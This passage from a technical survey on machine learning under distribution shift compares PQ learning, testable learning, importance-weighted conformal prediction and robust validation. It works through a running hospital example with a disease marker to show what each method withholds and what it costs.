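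For the other direction, they start with a learner that accepts or rejects whole test sets. If it accepts, no single patient needs rejecting. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between a training sample and a test sample. Its decision must then change at some point as the inputs of one sample are replaced, one at a time, by those of the other, and this gives a weak test for whether a single input came from $P$ or $Q$. The algorithm uses such tests to divide the inputs into regions and runs the learner again within each region. It stops dividing a region when the learner accepts there or when nearly all the region's inputs come from one hospital. It then rejects patients in regions made up almost entirely of test inputs. The algorithm does not use the standard methods for strengthening a weak test because they reweight the data, and an acceptance would then apply to the reweighted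 test distribution and not to the real one.

Earlier work had shown that PQ learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas, a problem that researchers have failed to solve efficiently for decades. (A DNF formula is a list of alternatives such as "fever and cough, or rash and headache".) The equivalence implies that accepting or rejecting whole test sets is just as hard, even if no input lies close to the boundary. The obstacle is computing time, since the amount of data needed is moderate. An efficient method for halfspaces therefore probably needs an assumption about the training distribution.

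Label queries avoid this obstacle. Klivans and colleagues let the learner query the labels of inputs it chooses, before it receives any test inputs. The learner can then locate the boundary accurately and accept only inputs well away from it. A change of coordinates moves a good share of the remaining training inputs away from the boundary, and the algorithm repeats the procedure until few are left. This gives an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces without any assumption about either input distribution. In a hospital, however, the chosen inputs may be combinations of test results that no patient has, which a doctor could not diagnose.

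Other work has extended the positive results for simple training distributions. Earlier efficient PQ algorithms needed sandwiching polynomials whose squared gap is small on average. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is enough for the gap itself to be small on average, which polynomials of much lower degree can often achieve. For DNF formulas with $s$ alternatives and uniformly distributed yes-no inputs, the running time falls from about $d^{\sqrt s}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$.

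Their algorithm first trains a classifier. Among the inputs that the classifier labels "ill", it looks for a polynomial that is much larger on average in the test data than in the training data. It rejects the inputs where this polynomial is very large, does the same for the label "healthy", and repeats. Each step removes far more test inputs than training inputs. The remaining test inputs need not match the training distribution, but no low-degree polynomial may show them to be more than a fixed number of times as common as in the training data. This looser condition is necessary because a match is sometimes impossible. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and test inputs between 0 and 1. A learner that accepts most training inputs must then accept most test inputs too, and these will never have the same moments as the training data.

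If the learner may reject a share $\eta$ of training patients, Chandrasekaran and colleagues guarantee an error on accepted test inputs of at most

$$\lambda_Q+\frac{\lambda_P+\min_{f\in H}R_P(f)}{\eta}+\epsilon,$$

where $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_Q$ are the training and test parts of the joint error. If the best rule is wrong about 1% of patients in each hospital and $\eta$ is 10%, the limit is 21% plus $\epsilon$. For the marker under covariate shift it is above 100%. The method is therefore of little use for a noisy diagnosis, even though its limit depends on the joint error more favourably than earlier ones did.

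*Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) reduces the degree needed for rules that combine $k$ halfspaces from exponential in $k$ to about $k^5$ when inputs are normally distributed. This is a theoretical advance but not yet a usable test, because $k^5$ is already 243 for three halfspaces, before constants.

Even when nothing has shifted, the usual guarantee for imperfect rules allows up to three times the lowest possible error, which for the marker is the 48% found earlier. This made it hard to carry over lower bounds from ordinary learning. Stavropoulos instead requires the shift multiaccuracy error to be small. He then shows that, for halfspaces with normal training inputs, any algorithm that uses the data only through averages, as gradient descent and moment methods do, needs time of at least about $d^{1/\epsilon}$.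 The previous lower bound was about $d^{\log(1/\epsilon)}$, and the best known algorithm takes about $d^{1/\epsilon^2}$.

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) state in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* that when each input consists of 100 yes-no answers, testing whether two input distributions are equal in total variation takes on the order of $2^{50}$ samples. Their test, like the discrepancy, considers only differences that some rule in a given class can detect. The number of samples it needs depends on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best rule in the class can match random coin tosses on $m$ inputs. If this complexity is at most $\epsilon/16$, about $m$ samples plus a number of order $1/\epsilon^2$ are enough. If it is above $4\epsilon$, the test needs at least on the order of $\sqrt m$ samples. Stavropoulos also shows that such a test and an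 ordinary learning algorithm are together enough for his version of testable learning, and that any learner of this kind provides such a test. The Rademacher complexity therefore also determines, up to a square, how much data the learner needs.

### Prediction sets with importance weights

A predictor can also be cautious by reporting several possible labels. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, does this for any trained model:

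1. Set aside some labelled records that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score that says how badly the model's prediction fits the true label, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave to that label.
3. Find the threshold $t$ that a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores do not exceed.
4. For a new patient, report every label whose score is at most $t$.

With a small correction to the threshold, the reported set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the new patient comes from the same distribution. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model produces large sets.

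Under covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each score by the importance weight $w(x_i)$. For a new patient with input $x$, the threshold is the smallest $t$ such that

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le t}w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)+w(x)}\ge1-\alpha,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of record $i$. If no score is large enough, $t$ is infinite and the set contains every label. The new patient's own weight appears only in the denominator, so it makes the rule more cautious about unusual patients. Suppose there are 1,000 records with a single carrier, whose weight is 400, and the other weights are 0.6. For a new carrier, the fraction can never exceed $1000/1400=71\%$, so a developer who wants 80% coverage must report both labels.

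The same method handles label shift with weights that depend on the label, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

The marker model predicts a 60% disease risk for carriers and 10% for everyone else. The next table lists the score of each patient's true label and how common that score is, first among the training records and then after weighting for each kind of shift.

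| Patient | Score | Training | Covariate-shift weights | Label-shift weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no marker | 0.1 | 72% | 54% | 36% |
| Ill, marker | 0.4 | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| Healthy, marker | 0.6 | 8% | 16% | 4% |
| Ill, no marker | 0.9 | 8% | 6% | 24% |

For 80% coverage, the unweighted threshold is 0.4, because 84% of training scores are at or below 0.4. Carriers then get the set "ill" and everyone else gets "healthy", which matches the marker rule. With covariate-shift weights, only 78% of the weighted scores are at or below 0.4, so the threshold rises to 0.6 and carriers get both labels. With label-shift weights, the threshold rises to 0.9 and every patient gets both labels.

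| Weights | Carriers | Others | True coverage: covariate shift | Hidden age difference | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ill | Healthy | 78% | 70% | 72% |
| Covariate shift | Both | Healthy | 94% | 94% | 76% |
| Label shift | Both | Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The covariate-shift weights also happen to give enough coverage for the hidden age difference, but not for label shift. Their coverage is at least $94\%-s$, with $s$ as defined earlier for conditional shift, so it is at least 80% if the disease rates change by no more than 14 points on average.

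Coverage is also an average over patients. In the second row, the sets are always right for carriers, but every ill patient without the marker gets the set "healthy", so a doctor who relied on the 94% would miss all of these patients.

Tibshirani and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the shift is a covariate shift, that every test input could occur in training, and that the developer knows the weights up to a common factor. They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with an artificial shift and a coverage target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, unweighted intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted test points on average, and intervals with the true weights covered 90.8%. Weighting made coverage vary more between splits because it reduces the effective sample size. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*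 (2021) points out that the threshold can also fall if the shift makes easy inputs more common.

*KMM-CP* (2026) obtains the weights from a selective form of kernel mean matching. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) starts from the problem that the usual guarantee is an average over all possible calibration samples. A hospital has only one sample, and the prediction sets built from it may contain the true answer too rarely. The paper shows that aiming for somewhat higher coverage gives a guarantee that holds with high probability for the sample at hand, and extends this result to capped and estimated weights. It also criticises bounds that depend on the largest weight. In its example, one small group has a weight of about 21 and all other inputs have a weight of about 0.99. Such a bound treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller,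 although the group makes up only about 1% of the test inputs.

### Prediction sets for every shift within a divergence

A developer who cannot defend covariate shift can choose a threshold that works for every distribution within a given divergence. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, leave the model unchanged and ask how far its coverage could fall. Suppose a share $\beta$ of training scores is at most $t$. With the chi-square divergence as defined earlier and a radius $\rho$, the adversary can reduce this share to no less than

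$$g_\rho(\beta)=\max\bigl(\beta-\sqrt{\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)},\,0\bigr).$$

(Cauchois and colleagues' formula has $2\rho$ instead of $\rho$, which is consistent with a chi-square divergence that includes a factor of one half.) The developer finds the $\beta$ for which $g_\rho(\beta)=1-\alpha$ and uses the ordinary threshold for that higher level. For 80% coverage and $\rho=0.25$, the radius that just contains the covariate-shift hospital, $\beta$ is 92.9%. Only 92% of the marker model's training scores are at most 0.6, so the threshold rises to 0.9 and every patient gets both labels. Importance weighting met the same coverage target while giving 60% of patients a single label because, unlike robust validation, it uses the test inputs.

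In return, robust validation allows any kind of shift within the radius, including conditional shift. Its guarantee weakens gradually when the shift exceeds the radius. If the true divergence is 1.00, as it is for label shift, a threshold at the 92.9% level still guarantees about 67% coverage in large samples.

To choose the radius, Cauchois and colleagues pick random directions in the input space, find the worst-covered group of at least a given size in the labelled data along each one, and set the radius so that coverage is sufficient for most directions. In the hospital example, with groups of at least 20% of patients, the worst-covered group is the carriers. Covering 80% of them requires a threshold of 0.6, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.20. This gives the developer the same sets as covariate-shift weights, without any test inputs. But those sets cover only 76% under label shift,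 and the developer could not tell this from the training records. Cauchois and colleagues describe their way of estimating the shift as heuristic.

### What caution costs and where it is practical

The four approaches differ in what they withhold and in what the developer has to believe about the labels.

| Approach | What it withholds | Assumption about labels | Main practical obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
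| PQ learning | Predictions for single inputs | One rule fits both distributions | Finding the best rule in a class repeatedly |
| Testable learning | All predictions for a test set | One rule fits both, or nearly | A simple, known training distribution |
| Weighted conformal sets | A single answer for some inputs | Covariate shift or label shift | Accurate importance weights |
| Robust validation | A single answer for some inputs | Any change within the radius | Choosing the radius |

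Both kinds of prediction set work with large neural networks, since they need only the network's scores and some held-out records. Cauchois and colleagues tested theirs on newly collected versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. Rejectron is harder to transfer because, like the disagreement-discrepancy bound, it depends on a well-trained critic. A poorly trained one misses contradictions, which leaves errors in the accepted set. The moment test is impractical for raw images, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values and 11 billion pairwise products, and the distribution of such images is far from normal.

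Refusals can also affect some groups more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning when the training data under-represent some people, as with commercial systems that guess gender from photographs and often fail on dark-skinned faces. Refusing to classify those faces would reduce the errors but deny the same people the service. They recommend collecting more diverse training data instead, even at greater expense, or not using machine learning at all.

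At the test hospital, reporting both labels for carriers sends 40% of patients to a doctor. This is expensive, but it gives the developer the carriers' diagnoses, which are needed to tell the possible shifts apart. The developer would learn nothing about patients without the marker, because the model still labels them healthy and nobody examines them.
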